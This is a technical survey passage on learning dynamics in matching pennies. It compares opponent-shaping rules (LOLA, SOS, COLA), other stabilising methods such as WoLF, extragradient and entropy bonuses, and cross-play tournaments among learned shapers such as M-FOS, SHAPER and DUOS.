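When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. In matching pennies, the resulting prediction error is small. Player 1 predicts that player 2 will respond only to a, but player 2's actual update also shrinks its own leaning b. The error disappears as the pair approaches the equilibrium.

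In other games, the shaping term can push LOLA agents away from a good outcome, meaning a stable fixed point. At such a point, every player's gradient is zero and, to a first approximation, naive learning with infinitely small steps would not carry nearby players further away. Naive learners and look-ahead learners that start exactly at a stable fixed point stay there, but LOLA agents may leave because the shaping term can be non-zero even when every gradient is zero.

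Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with the tandem game, in which two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. Player 1 chooses how hard to pedal, x, and player 2 chooses y, and each can pick any number. They try to minimise the losses

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer unless their efforts roughly cancel. The stable fixed points are all the pairs with x + y = 1, where the two losses sum to zero. A LOLA agent pedals harder because it expects a naive opponent to ease off in response. The opponent does the same, and both end up worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

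With both rates at 0.1, LOLA agents can settle only where x + y = 4/3. In 300 runs at that setting, their losses averaged 4/9, compared with zero at the stable fixed points. A smaller rate reduces the harm but also slows learning.

This failure, LOLA's best-known defect, can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because the shaping term then equals the anticipation term, which is zero whenever the opponent's gradient is zero. Letcher proved that, under a mild technical condition and with small enough rates, LOLA converges to stable fixed points in such games from any nearby start. Matching pennies is therefore a favourable test for LOLA.

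### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. SOS is equivalent to the look-ahead rule at p = 0 and to full LOLA at p = 1. Any fixed p above zero would still move agents off some stable fixed points, so SOS recalculates p at every update as the smaller of two limits.

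One limit on p depends on whether the shaping term and the look-ahead update point in broadly the same direction. If they do, p can be 1. If they conflict, SOS reduces p enough that the combined update keeps a positive component along the look-ahead direction. This prevents the agents from settling anywhere that is not a fixed point of the game.

The other limit on p depends on how close the players are to a fixed point. When the length of their combined gradient falls below a threshold, which Letcher and colleagues set to 0.1 in the dilemma, p can be no larger than the square of that length. The shaping term then shrinks toward zero before it can push the agents away from the fixed point.

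With small enough steps, SOS provably converges to stable fixed points when it starts near them, and it almost never converges to a saddle point, which is stable in some directions and unstable in others. In the tandem game, it reached the stable fixed points in every run. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) calls the corrections ad hoc, and the thresholds do come from what the proof requires, not from any account of how opponents learn. SOS agents also still treat each other as naive learners.

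In matching pennies, these safeguards only slow learning down. The shaping term never conflicts with the look-ahead update there, so the comparison of directions has no effect. But once the pair is within 0.1 of the equilibrium, SOS removes nearly all of the shaping term, which provides half of the damping. With both rates at 0.1, full LOLA reduces the squared distance by about 3% per update, while SOS reduces it by about 1%. Ranking the rules by speed in this game would therefore favor LOLA, even though it fails in the tandem game.

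### Higher-order LOLA and COLA

A more direct response to the false assumption is to assume a smarter opponent. Second-order LOLA treats the opponent as an ordinary LOLA agent, third-order LOLA treats it as a second-order agent, and so on. But in self-play, each agent still wrongly assumes its opponent is one level below it. Foerster and colleagues tested second-order LOLA only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Letcher tried it in a game much like the tandem game, in which both agents could have lost nothing. Ordinary LOLA agents lost about 3 each, and second-order agents lost about 2.4.

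Willi and colleagues look for a pair of update rules with which each player correctly anticipates the other's update. Let f₁ and f₂ be the changes that the two players make at any given pair of policies. The rules are consistent if f₁ is the gradient step that player 1 would take knowing that player 2 will change its policy by f₂, and vice versa. If the updates converge as the order of LOLA increases, their limit is consistent under some technical conditions.

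The updates from successively higher orders of LOLA do not always converge. Consistent LOLA (COLA) therefore trains two neural networks to output the players' updates, adjusting them until each update is nearly the LOLA response to the other. The remaining error is the consistency loss. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA needs a further order of derivative.

Willi and colleagues tested these rules on one-shot matching pennies, with each policy stored as the log-odds of heads. They used the same value for the step size and the look-ahead rate. The table gives the average consistency loss over 1,000 random pairs of policies.

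| Rate | LOLA | Second-order LOLA | Fourth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 6.56 | 0.002 |

At rates of 1 and below, higher orders are more consistent and outperform COLA, but the differences are small because all the rules give almost exactly the same update direction. At rates of 5 and above, each higher order is worse than the one before.

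The turning point matches a simple calculation. If the players adjust their leanings directly at a rate r, every two additional orders change the update by 2r² times as much as the previous two did. These changes shrink toward zero if r is below about 0.71 and grow if it is above. When the players' probabilities are near one half, a rate applied to log-odds has a quarter of the effect, so the limit corresponds to a rate of about 2.8 in the table.

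Willi and colleagues found that at a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at low rates. They also proved that in the version with leanings, LOLA and SOS diverge at every rate above 1, but there is a consistent update that converges at every rate. The next table shows the factor by which one update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium in this version. A rate of 2.5 in this version corresponds to a rate of 10 in log-odds.

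| Rate | Naive | Look-ahead rule | Full LOLA | Consistent update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.26 |
| 2.5 | 7.25 | 34 | 139 | 0.04 |

Full LOLA already diverges at 0.9, because its two corrections together overshoot. At 0.5 it converges slightly faster than the consistent update.

Consistent update rules do not correct LOLA's arrogance. Letcher had suggested that LOLA loses stable fixed points partly because its agents misjudge each other. Willi and colleagues disproved this by finding a consistent pair of rules for the tandem game that preserves none of its stable fixed points. At a rate of 1, these rules move both players 4 units away from any stable fixed point. The trained COLA agents also did not recover the stable fixed points.

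COLA's advantage in matching pennies also has a simpler explanation than better modelling of the opponent, which is that COLA takes smaller steps. In the version with leanings, the consistent update is exactly full LOLA's update divided by 1 + 2r², where r is the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 2.5, each step is 13.5 times smaller. Full LOLA could get the same result with the look-ahead rate kept at 2.5 and the step size reduced to about 0.19.

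## Other learning rules that settle in matching pennies

Two learners can settle in matching pennies without either trying to influence what the other learns. Some rules that achieve this vary the learning rate, others correct each step with a second gradient, and others change the reward. Most of the experiments used players with no memory, who each adjust a single probability. Memory-one players near the equilibrium move in roughly five separate circles, so a rule that damps one circle should damp all five, but these experiments do not test that.

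### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed that a player should learn slowly when it is winning and fast when it is losing. They called this "win or learn fast", or WoLF. A player is winning if its current policy earns more against the current opponent than its equilibrium policy would. In matching pennies the equilibrium policy earns zero, so player 1 is winning when ab is positive, where a and b are again the two players' leanings towards heads. The updates are

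a ← a + d₁ · b

b ← b − d₂ · a

Here d₁ is a slow rate s when player 1 is winning and a fast rate f when it is losing, and d₂ works the same way for player 2.

Suppose player 1 is at one half and player 2 leans towards heads. Player 1 begins to lean towards heads too, which makes it the winner. It therefore moves slowly, while player 2 moves quickly back to one half. When player 2 gets there, player 1's lean is √(s/f) times as large as player 2's was at the start. The players then swap roles, and the same reduction occurs in every quarter turn. If the fast rate is twice the slow one and the steps are tiny, each full turn cuts the distance from the equilibrium to a quarter of what it was. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05, finite steps undo part of this reduction, and the pair needs about 230 updates to get from a distance of 0.2 to 0.01.

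Chasnov and colleagues found that fixed unequal rates do not have this effect and only stretch the circle. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) attributes the benefit of WoLF to predictability, since a slow learner's policy is more stable and therefore easier for a fast learner to adapt to.

Bowling and Veloso proved that two WoLF players converge in two-player, two-action games if the steps are infinitely small and each player can see the other's strategy. A player also needs to know its equilibrium policy to tell whether it is winning. The practical version, WoLF policy hill-climbing, instead uses the average of the player's past policies, and it estimates each action's value from the rewards the player receives. In rock-paper-scissors, this version converged to the equilibrium, while plain hill-climbing did not.

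Srinivasan and colleagues object that early remedies of this kind could not directly use function approximators such as neural networks and were tested almost entirely on one-shot games. These objections are a little too strong in the case of WoLF. In *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, Bowling (2003) combined it with policy gradients and tested it on a card game with an intractably large number of states and on an adversarial robot task.

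### Extragradient and optimistic updates

An extragradient learner takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then uses that slope to step from its original position. The trial step for both players is the naive one:

a′ = a + d · b

b′ = b − d · a

The real step is then

a ← a + d · b′ = (1 − d²)a + d · b

b ← b − d · a′ = (1 − d²)b − d · a

Squaring and adding the two lines shows that each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

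(1 − d²)² + d² = 1 − d² + d⁴

This is below 1 for every d between 0 and 1. At d = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so the pair needs about 600 updates to get from 0.2 to 0.01, compared with about 21 at d = 0.7. The arithmetic is the same as for the look-ahead rule with a look-ahead rate of d, but an extragradient player does not need to know its opponent's payoffs, because it only measures its own slope again after both players have moved.

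The drawback is that each update needs two gradients, and so two batches of rounds when the gradients come from play. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, consider the trial batch wasted because it does not directly improve the policy.

Optimistic updates avoid the second batch by assuming that the slope will change again as it just did:

a ← a + d(2b − b_previous)

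b ← b − d(2a − a_previous)

If d is at most 1/2, the factor by which each update multiplies the squared distance soon settles at (1 + √(1 − 4d²))/2. At d = 0.1 this gives about 590 updates, each using one gradient. The rule diverges if d is above about 0.58, whereas extragradient converges for d below 1.

The two methods behave similarly when the payoffs are fixed, but *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism* (2024) shows that they can differ when the payoffs change periodically. For example, if the players swap the roles of matcher and mismatcher after every update, extragradient learners still approach the equilibrium at the usual rate, because both of their slopes come from the current payoffs. Optimistic learners, however, extrapolate from a slope with the wrong sign, and at d = 0.1 their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 3% every two updates.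 An experimenter who alternates seats to train one agent in both roles could run into this problem.

Ordinary momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each new step, looks similar but makes the learners diverge faster. *Negative Momentum* (2026) notes that gradient learning does not converge in games like this when momentum is carried over directly from minimisation. At d = 0.01, two naive learners increase their squared distance by 0.01% per update, or by about 6% with a typical momentum of 0.9. Many standard optimisers include momentum by default, so a paper that reports a naive baseline should say whether it was on. Negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous change, damps the circling if the players take turns. At a momentum of −0.5 and d = 0.1, the squared distance falls by about 0.3% per round of turns.

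Sampling noise limits how close any of these learners can get to the equilibrium. If each slope is estimated from N independent rounds, extragradient learners fluctuate at a typical distance of about √(2/N) from it, which is 0.022 for batches of 4,000 and 0.45 for batches of ten. A smaller step does not reduce this distance, because it weakens the damping as much as the noise. A longer trial step can reduce it. With a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.1, the distance for batches of 4,000 falls to about 0.008.

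*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) raises a further difficulty for language models, where one approach treats training on human preferences as a zero-sum game. Optimistic gradient updates on probabilities require a projection back onto valid probabilities after each step, so they cannot be used with neural network policies.

### Competitive policy optimisation

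Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Policy Optimization*, have the players solve a small local game at every update. In matching pennies, player 1 chooses a change x in its leaning and player 2 chooses a change y. They maximise

Player 1: x·b + x·y − x²/(2d)

Player 2: −y·a − x·y − y²/(2d)

The first term in each line is the naive gain, the middle term is the interaction between the two players' changes, which naive learning leaves out, and the last term penalises large steps. At the equilibrium of this local game, x = d(b + y) and y = −d(a + x), so each player moves along the slope at the point where both will end up. Each step therefore divides the squared distance from the matching pennies equilibrium by 1 + d², whereas a step of naive learning multiplies it by 1 + d².

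This update works for any step size. At d = 0.1 it is no faster than extragradient, but it divides the squared distance by 2 at d = 1 and by 101 at d = 10. It can be written as an infinite series, in which naive learning is the first term and LOLA is the first two. Each player takes the other's change as given when choosing its own, so it anticipates the opponent without trying to steer it. Each player needs to know the opponent's parameters, and Prajapat and colleagues list relaxing that requirement as future work.

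They tested the method on one-shot matching pennies, with random starting policies, eight random seeds and batches of 1,000 trajectories. The basic version converged to one half at learning rates between 0.05 and 0.5, while naive learning diverged. They also tested a trust-region version, which limits how far the policies can move in one update, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It converged too, but naive learning with a trust region diverged at every limit they tried. The divergence comes from the direction of the naive step, and the limit changes only the step's length.

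In a grid-world soccer game, agents trained with the basic version won more than 74% of matches against naive learners and 72% against LOLA. This suggests the method is useful in games larger than matching pennies, although winning at soccer is not evidence that the agents reached an equilibrium.

### Training against the hardest opponent

Zhong and colleagues keep the gradient step but change how each learner's opponent is chosen. They train several pairs of players at once. Before each update, every player selects the opponent in this population that currently does best against it, and trains against that opponent. A matcher that leans towards heads will then face the opponent that leans most towards tails, which pushes the matcher back towards playing heads half the time. This requires at least one opponent that leans the other way, so a population of near-identical agents would lose the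 benefit.

With four pairs, the players settled close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from 1,024 samples at a fixed step size of 0.03. Naive learners that started with the same policies circled instead of settling. Zhong and colleagues also proved that players using sampled gradients converge with high probability to an approximate equilibrium in a class of games that includes matching pennies. The proof does not cover neural networks in general. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many samples.

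A simpler option is to train against a randomly chosen past opponent. This resembles fictitious play, whose convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. Random selection was the slowest method in Zhong and colleagues' soccer experiment, which they attribute to the many samples it uses on weak opponents.

### Bonuses for randomness

In all the rules so far, the players' own rewards still give them no reason to prefer one half. An entropy bonus supplies one. Entropy measures how random a policy is. For two actions it is

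H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2 and zero for a pure strategy. A player with a bonus of strength η (eta) maximises its return plus ηH. Near one half, the slope of H with respect to the leaning a is about −a, so the updates are approximately

a ← a + d(b − ηa)

b ← b + d(−a − ηb)

These are LOLA's updates in one-shot matching pennies, with η in place of the look-ahead rate, so the pair settles just as fast. Near the equilibrium of this game, a learner that shapes its opponent is indistinguishable from one that is biased towards random play.

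Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, give the most detailed account of how such a bonus works when the players' actions also change the state of their environment. Matching pennies with memory-one players is a game of this kind, because the previous outcome acts as the state. Their agents are actor-critic learners. A "critic" estimates the value of each action in each state, and an "actor" more slowly shifts probability towards the better actions. If z is the log-odds of heads in some state and D is the estimated advantage of heads over tails there, then

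dz/dt = D − ηz

Without the bonus, z accumulates every past advantage permanently. The bonus makes old advantages fade over a time of about 1/η, so a player can keep a strong preference for heads only while heads keeps earning more.

Geng and colleagues proved that when a set of starting policies learns without the bonus, the set may stretch in some directions and shrink in others, but its volume, weighted in a suitable way, stays the same. The set therefore can't shrink to a point, and no equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability can attract all the policies around it. The bonus makes the volume shrink, and an equilibrium becomes stable once η exceeds the fastest rate at which learning amplifies small deviations. That rate is zero at the coin-flipping equilibrium of matching pennies, so any positive bonus is enough if the steps are small.

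Their test game has two states. Player 1 is the matcher in state A, and player 2 is the matcher in state B. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The state changes whenever player 1 plays heads. Without a bonus, agents that valued only immediate rewards moved in closed loops in each state. At high discount factors, their learning became chaotic. At γ = 0.95, shifting each of the four starting probabilities by 0.001 put the players on a very different path.

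At η = 0.1 the chaos disappeared at every discount factor examined. At γ = 0.95, all ten plotted paths from randomly chosen starting policies spiralled in to one half in both states. These paths came from the equations, which assume that the critic has accurate values before the actor updates its policy, so real agents with noisy critics may do less well.

### The same bonus in a Prisoner's Dilemma

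Geng and colleagues also tried the bonus in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defection damages a shared environment. In the prosperous state, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −1. Any defection moves both players to a degraded state, where they receive nothing. They have a 5% chance of leaving it each round, so they stay for 20 rounds on average.

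Patient agents can sustain cooperation here without a bonus, but agents who start with a strong tendency to defect stay trapped in defection. At γ = 0.9, the outcome depended on the strength of the bonus:

- At η = 0.5, about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection.
- At η = 1.5, every starting policy that gave both actions some probability led to cooperation.
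- At η = 3 and above, the bonus began to undermine cooperation as well. Solving the study's equations for η = 5.5 gives players who cooperate only about 51% of the time in the prosperous state, which is hardly better than flipping a coin.

The bonus keeps defectors trying cooperation often enough to discover that a prosperous environment is worth preserving, though it does not reward cooperation itself. This is not tit-for-tat reciprocity, because the agents see only the state of the environment and not each other's last move. One change to a learning rule can thus help in both games for different reasons, by damping a rotation in matching pennies and removing a bad resting point in this dilemma.

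### What the bonus costs when the equilibrium is not one half

In ordinary matching pennies, the equilibrium is the most random policy available, so a bonus for randomness pushes agents toward it. Zhong and colleagues use a skewed version of the game in which the equilibrium is not the most random policy.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
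| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |

If player 2 plays heads with probability q, heads earns player 1 an average of 2q and tails earns 2 − 3q. These are equal at q = 2/5. The same calculation for player 2 gives p = 3/5, and player 1 then earns 0.8 per round. With an entropy bonus, the players come to rest where

5q − 2 = η ln(p/(1 − p))

3 − 5p = η ln(q/(1 − q))

The left-hand sides are each player's advantage from playing heads over tails. Both are zero at the true equilibrium, but the right-hand sides are not, so the players settle elsewhere.

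| Bonus η | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads | Player 1's exploitability | Player 2's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60.7% | 40.9% | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 62.0% | 44.9% | 0.041 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 60.9% | 48.9% | 0.018 | 0.177 |

At η = 0.5, which worked well in the ordinary game, an opponent of player 2 could earn almost 0.1 per round more than the value of the game. Player 1 has also moved away from one half, because its resting point depends mainly on player 2's incentives. A plot of the two policies would still show them settling, and a test on ordinary matching pennies would not reveal the error at any value of η.

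Extragradient, optimistic updates, competitive policy optimisation and LOLA do not have this bias, because their corrections vanish wherever both players' gradients are zero. The population method of Zhong and colleagues also found the 60/40 equilibrium in their experiments. Adding the skewed game to the test is therefore an easy way to tell whether a rule finds equilibria or is only biased towards probabilities of one half.

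An experimenter can reduce the bias by shrinking the bonus during training, though this also weakens the damping. *Asymmetric Perturbation* (2025) proves that learners almost never reach an exact equilibrium while both players' payoffs include such a perturbation, and proposes perturbing only one player's. In the skewed game, if only player 1 gets the entropy bonus, player 2's payoffs are unchanged, so player 1 still settles at exactly p = 3/5. Player 2 settles at about 44% when η = 0.5. A second run with the bonus given to player 2 instead would recover player 2's equilibrium strategy.

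Another remedy is to pull each player towards a running average of its own past policies instead of towards one half. The pull disappears once the policy stops changing, so it does not move the equilibrium. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) studies one such rule, the "lagging anchor", in matching pennies, with players who estimate each other's strategies from a discounted average of past choices. The rule converges without noise, but errors in these estimates keep restarting the rotation that the anchor damps, so the players continue to fluctuate in rough cycles around the equilibrium.

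### Steering from outside

A third party can also make naive learners settle by changing their rewards as they learn. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) train a "mediator" that gives the players extra rewards and tries to bring them to a target policy while keeping those rewards small. In matching pennies, the learners cycled without the extra rewards and reached the equilibrium with them. A mediator that could give more reward got them closer.

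Their proof that steering is possible relies on payments that make each action's advantage proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its current probability. These payments pull the policy towards a chosen target, much as an entropy bonus pulls it towards uniform play. They avoid the entropy bonus's bias in the skewed game only if the mediator already knows the equilibrium.

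*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) considers a controller that must first learn how the players update. Across 100 starting points in matching pennies, the best of three methods ended with an average error of about 0.1 in each player's probability. The other two ended with errors of roughly 0.2 and 0.3, and the worst method's average cost was over ten million times that of the best. Even 0.1 is twice the 0.05 tolerance that guarantees low exploitability. If the payments then stopped, naive learners would resume circling the equilibrium at about the distance where the controller left them.

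## Matches against different learners, including language models

A learner that settles at one half against a copy of itself can still lose to a different opponent. The two copies learn at the same speed and remember the same number of rounds, so neither can exploit a weakness that both have. Cross-play, in which different learners play each other, can reveal such weaknesses, and its scores are unusually easy to interpret in matching pennies.

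### What a gain against another learner measures

No player can gain on average against an opponent who plays heads with probability one half in every situation. If a learner earns 0.20 per round, which means winning 60% of rounds, its opponent must have deviated from one half. A policy's exploitability is what a best response would win from it, so no player can earn more than that against it in an episode. A mean gain of 0.20 over a hundred episodes therefore shows that the loser's exploitability averaged at least 0.20.

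A score of zero is much weaker evidence, because the opponent may have randomised well or the learner may have failed to detect that it didn't. A player that flips a fair coin scores zero on average against every opponent, so a tournament in this game rewards exploiting other players, which the equilibrium policy never does.

The score should cover the whole learning period, starting from many random pairs of policies, because learners that circle take turns at being ahead.

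Every learner also needs to play both roles. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that a policy trained as the matcher does as badly in the mismatcher's role as it did well in its own. They found that Lu and colleagues had trained one comparison method, M-MAML, as player 1 and then used it as player 2 as well, which makes their IMP figures for it meaningless. M-MAML learns a good starting policy and then follows the naive gradient.

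The usual remedy is to train each method twice, but relabelling would also work. If the mismatcher swaps the labels on its own heads and tails, it wins whenever the labels match, so it can use a matcher's policy.

### How a player can keep beating a learner

A fixed policy cannot beat a competent learner for long. If it plays heads with a probability other than one half, the learner will find a response that wins, and at one half neither player wins on average. To keep winning, a player must keep changing its policy as the opponent learns, which Cooijmans and colleagues call dynamical exploitation.

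The simplest case is a naive learner without memory. Let b be its leaning towards heads and d its step size, and suppose that player 1, the matcher, can choose any leaning a before each update. Player 1 earns ab, and the learner then moves to b − da. Squaring the new leaning gives

(b − da)² = b² − 2d·ab + d²a²

Rearranging this and adding up over all updates gives player 1's total gain:

Σ ab = (b_first² − b_last²)/(2d) + (d/2) · Σ a²

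The first part is a one-off gain from the learner's starting distance and does not keep growing as play continues. The second part is at most d/2 per update, because a is never larger than 1. In the long run, player 1 can therefore earn at most half the learner's step size per round.

Player 1 can reach that limit by switching sides. Suppose d is 0.1 and the learner leans 0.05 towards heads. Player 1 plays only heads and earns 0.05 per round, and the learner shifts to lean 0.05 towards tails. Player 1 then switches to tails, earns 0.05 per round again, and the learner shifts back.

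A LOLA learner is no safer against this trick and would lose about 0.051 per round with a look-ahead rate of 0.5 and the same step size. LOLA's correction damps the rotation between two gradient learners, but this opponent doesn't follow a gradient and keeps pushing the learner from one side to the other.

Memory makes the calculation harder, because the learner then has five probabilities to adjust and the other player can affect how often each situation occurs. Large gains still probably require an opponent who takes large steps, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent's step size.

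### From LOLA to learned shapers

Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round robin against older learning algorithms, and in IMP it finished in the middle. This is roughly as expected for a rule that moves toward playing each side with probability one half, since a player who stays close to that wins or loses little. In later experiments by Lu and colleagues, LOLA earned only 0.02 per round against a naive learner.

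M-FOS, introduced by Lu and colleagues, earned 0.20 against a naive learner and 0.19 against LOLA. It treats the opponent's learning as a larger game in which each move is a whole episode of matching pennies. A neural network takes in the five probabilities that each player used in the last episode and chooses five new ones for its own player. The opponent then makes its usual update. Lu and colleagues trained the network to maximise its total return over 100 of these updates, without giving it the opponent's learning rule.

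In plots of the runs, LOLA gradually approaches the equilibrium against a naive learner, so neither player earns much. M-FOS gains by leading the naive learner round a cycle, staying one step ahead of it and repeatedly pulling it back to losing policies. Cooijmans and colleagues object that M-FOS has learned to act rather than to learn. It can jump to any policy between episodes, while its opponents can only take a gradient step.

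The result against LOLA is more informative than the one against the naive learner because it indicates that LOLA's stability depends on its opponent. LOLA agents mostly settle at one half in self-play, but in these matches LOLA's exploitability averaged at least 0.19.

M-FOS's gain also depends on how it is trained. Lu and colleagues tried two training methods and reported the better one for each game, which in IMP was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The other, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates the best network found so far, reached only 0.13 against the naive learner and 0.10 against LOLA. Lee and colleagues reproduced the PPO version and got 0.194 against the naive learner with the learning rate they found in Lu and colleagues' code. With the rate listed in the paper, which is ten times lower, they got 0.134, about a third less. Cooijmans and colleagues trained 30 M-FOS models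 with the original code and reproduced the published 0.20 and 0.19.

In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the meta-value of a pair of policies. The meta-value is the discounted sum of the returns that a player will earn over all later updates if both players continue to learn from there. Their player follows the gradient of this estimate instead of the gradient of the current return. Like M-FOS, it needs to see the opponent's policy, but it can only change its own policy gradually.

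It earned 0.24 per round against a naive learner and 0.30 against LOLA, with standard errors of 0.01. These averages come from 1,024 pairs of starting policies across ten trained networks, with 300 updates per pair. It earned only 0.01 against M-MAML, which Cooijmans and colleagues trained properly for both player roles.

Cooijmans and colleagues conclude that their method exploits naive and LOLA learners more than M-FOS does. The comparison may not be fair, because they report a learning rate of 25 for their method's IMP matches and 2.5 for the M-FOS matches. If these rates also applied to the opponents, as seems likely, their method faced a naive learner that took steps ten times as large and was easier to exploit. They did not test the two methods against each other.

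The higher rate might also explain why LOLA unexpectedly lost more than the naive learner. At a discount factor of 0.96, a rate of 25 on the normalised return is the same as a rate of 1 on the total return. If LOLA used that value for both its step size and its look-ahead rate, it would have been unstable near the equilibrium even without an opponent trying to exploit it.

### SHAPER and the need for memory

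M-FOS needs one network to choose policies and, in larger games, another to play. SHAPER, which Khan and colleagues introduced, does both with a single recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network chooses heads or tails directly in each round. Its memory persists across all the episodes it plays against one opponent, so it can record both what the opponent has just done and how the opponent has been changing. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to a network and moves towards the ones that score well.

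SHAPER played a version of IMP with finite episodes against naive learners trained by PPO on sampled play. It earned 0.9 per round, and M-FOS earned 0.8. A third method, the Good Shepherd, learned a policy that depends only on the previous round and stays fixed while the opponent learns. It earned 0.0, as expected from the argument about fixed policies.

To separate the effects of the two kinds of memory, Khan and colleagues ran an ablation that wiped SHAPER's memory between episodes, so it could no longer compare the opponent's present behaviour with its past. SHAPER's gain fell from 0.5 to zero when episodes had two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they had 100. In 100 rounds, SHAPER has enough time to work out an opponent's current policy from scratch and exploit it before the next update, which it cannot do in two.

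Gains of 0.8 and 0.9 are far above the 0.20 that M-FOS earned from Lu and colleagues' naive learner. An opponent that loses 0.9 per round loses 95% of rounds, so these PPO learners must have been almost deterministic for most of the match. Opponents called "naive learners" therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to beat.

Khan and colleagues also built a grid-world version in which agents walk around collecting two kinds of coin. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive their payoffs from matching pennies, and the coins each agent has collected determine its probability of playing each side. SHAPER earned 0.14 per episode and M-FOS earned 0.11, while the Good Shepherd again earned nothing.

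For the most useful baseline in that experiment, Khan and colleagues trained two naive learners together, froze one of them, and let a new naive learner train against it. The frozen agent lost 0.17 per episode. Its training had left it with a policy that a new learner could exploit, and a test against its original partner might well not have revealed this.

### The DUOS tournament

In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran the largest comparison in this game to test DUOS, their program for inventing a learning rule. The rule is a neural network with about 15,000 parameters. After each 20-round match, the network receives four numbers for each of the five situations: how often the situation came up, how often the opponent played heads there, the agent's own probability of heads, and the agent's average reward. It then outputs a change to the agent's log-odds in each situation.

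Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, then froze it. The agent still learns during a tournament because the frozen network keeps updating the agent's policy. They also run the network a second time with heads and tails swapped and average the two outputs, so that it cannot favour one side because of its name.

The IMP tournament compared seven methods. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that takes the moves of the last match as input instead of the opponent's policy. LOLA-OM is LOLA with opponent modelling, so it estimates the opponent's policy from observed moves. POLA-OM does the same with a variant of LOLA that penalises large changes in behaviour. Every pair played lifetimes of 50 matches in both seats, and a method's score is its average reward per round over all its opponents.

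| Entrant | What it receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | Its own observations in every round, remembered for the whole lifetime | 0.12 |
| DUOS | Moves and own rewards from the last match, own payoffs, own policy | 0.07 |
| M-FOS-H | Moves from the last match, own policy | 0.04 |
| POLA-OM | Opponent's moves, both players' payoffs, an assumption that the opponent is naive | 0.03 |
| M-FOS | Both players' policies from the last match | 0.01 |
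| LOLA-OM | The same as POLA-OM | −0.08 |
| Naive learner | Opponent's policy, exact gradient | −0.20 |

The three highest-scoring methods had no access to the opponent's policy or payoffs. The naive learner received the opponent's exact policy after every match but came last. This information was of little use because the method assumes that the next match will be the same as the last.

The next table gives the result of every pairing, as the row player's reward per round.

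| | SHAPER | DUOS | M-FOS-H | POLA-OM | M-FOS | LOLA-OM | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | – | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| **DUOS** | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| **M-FOS-H** | −0.15 | −0.01 | – | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| **POLA-OM** | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | – | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.12 | – | 0.16 | 0.47 |
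| **LOLA-OM** | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 | – | −0.02 |
| **Naive** | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.47 | 0.02 | – |

DUOS outscored its opponent in every pairing, but SHAPER won the tournament. Most of SHAPER's lead comes from its score of 0.35 against M-FOS. Without M-FOS, SHAPER would average 0.078 and DUOS 0.074. M-FOS also played SHAPER at a disadvantage, because it saw only a memory-one approximation of SHAPER's policy.

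DUOS beat every opponent, but this result is also less solid than it looks. Its gains against SHAPER, M-FOS-H and POLA-OM were about 0.01 per round or less, and at least one of its five training seeds failed to come out ahead against each of them. It won clearly only against LOLA-OM and the naive learner, where all five seeds came out ahead.

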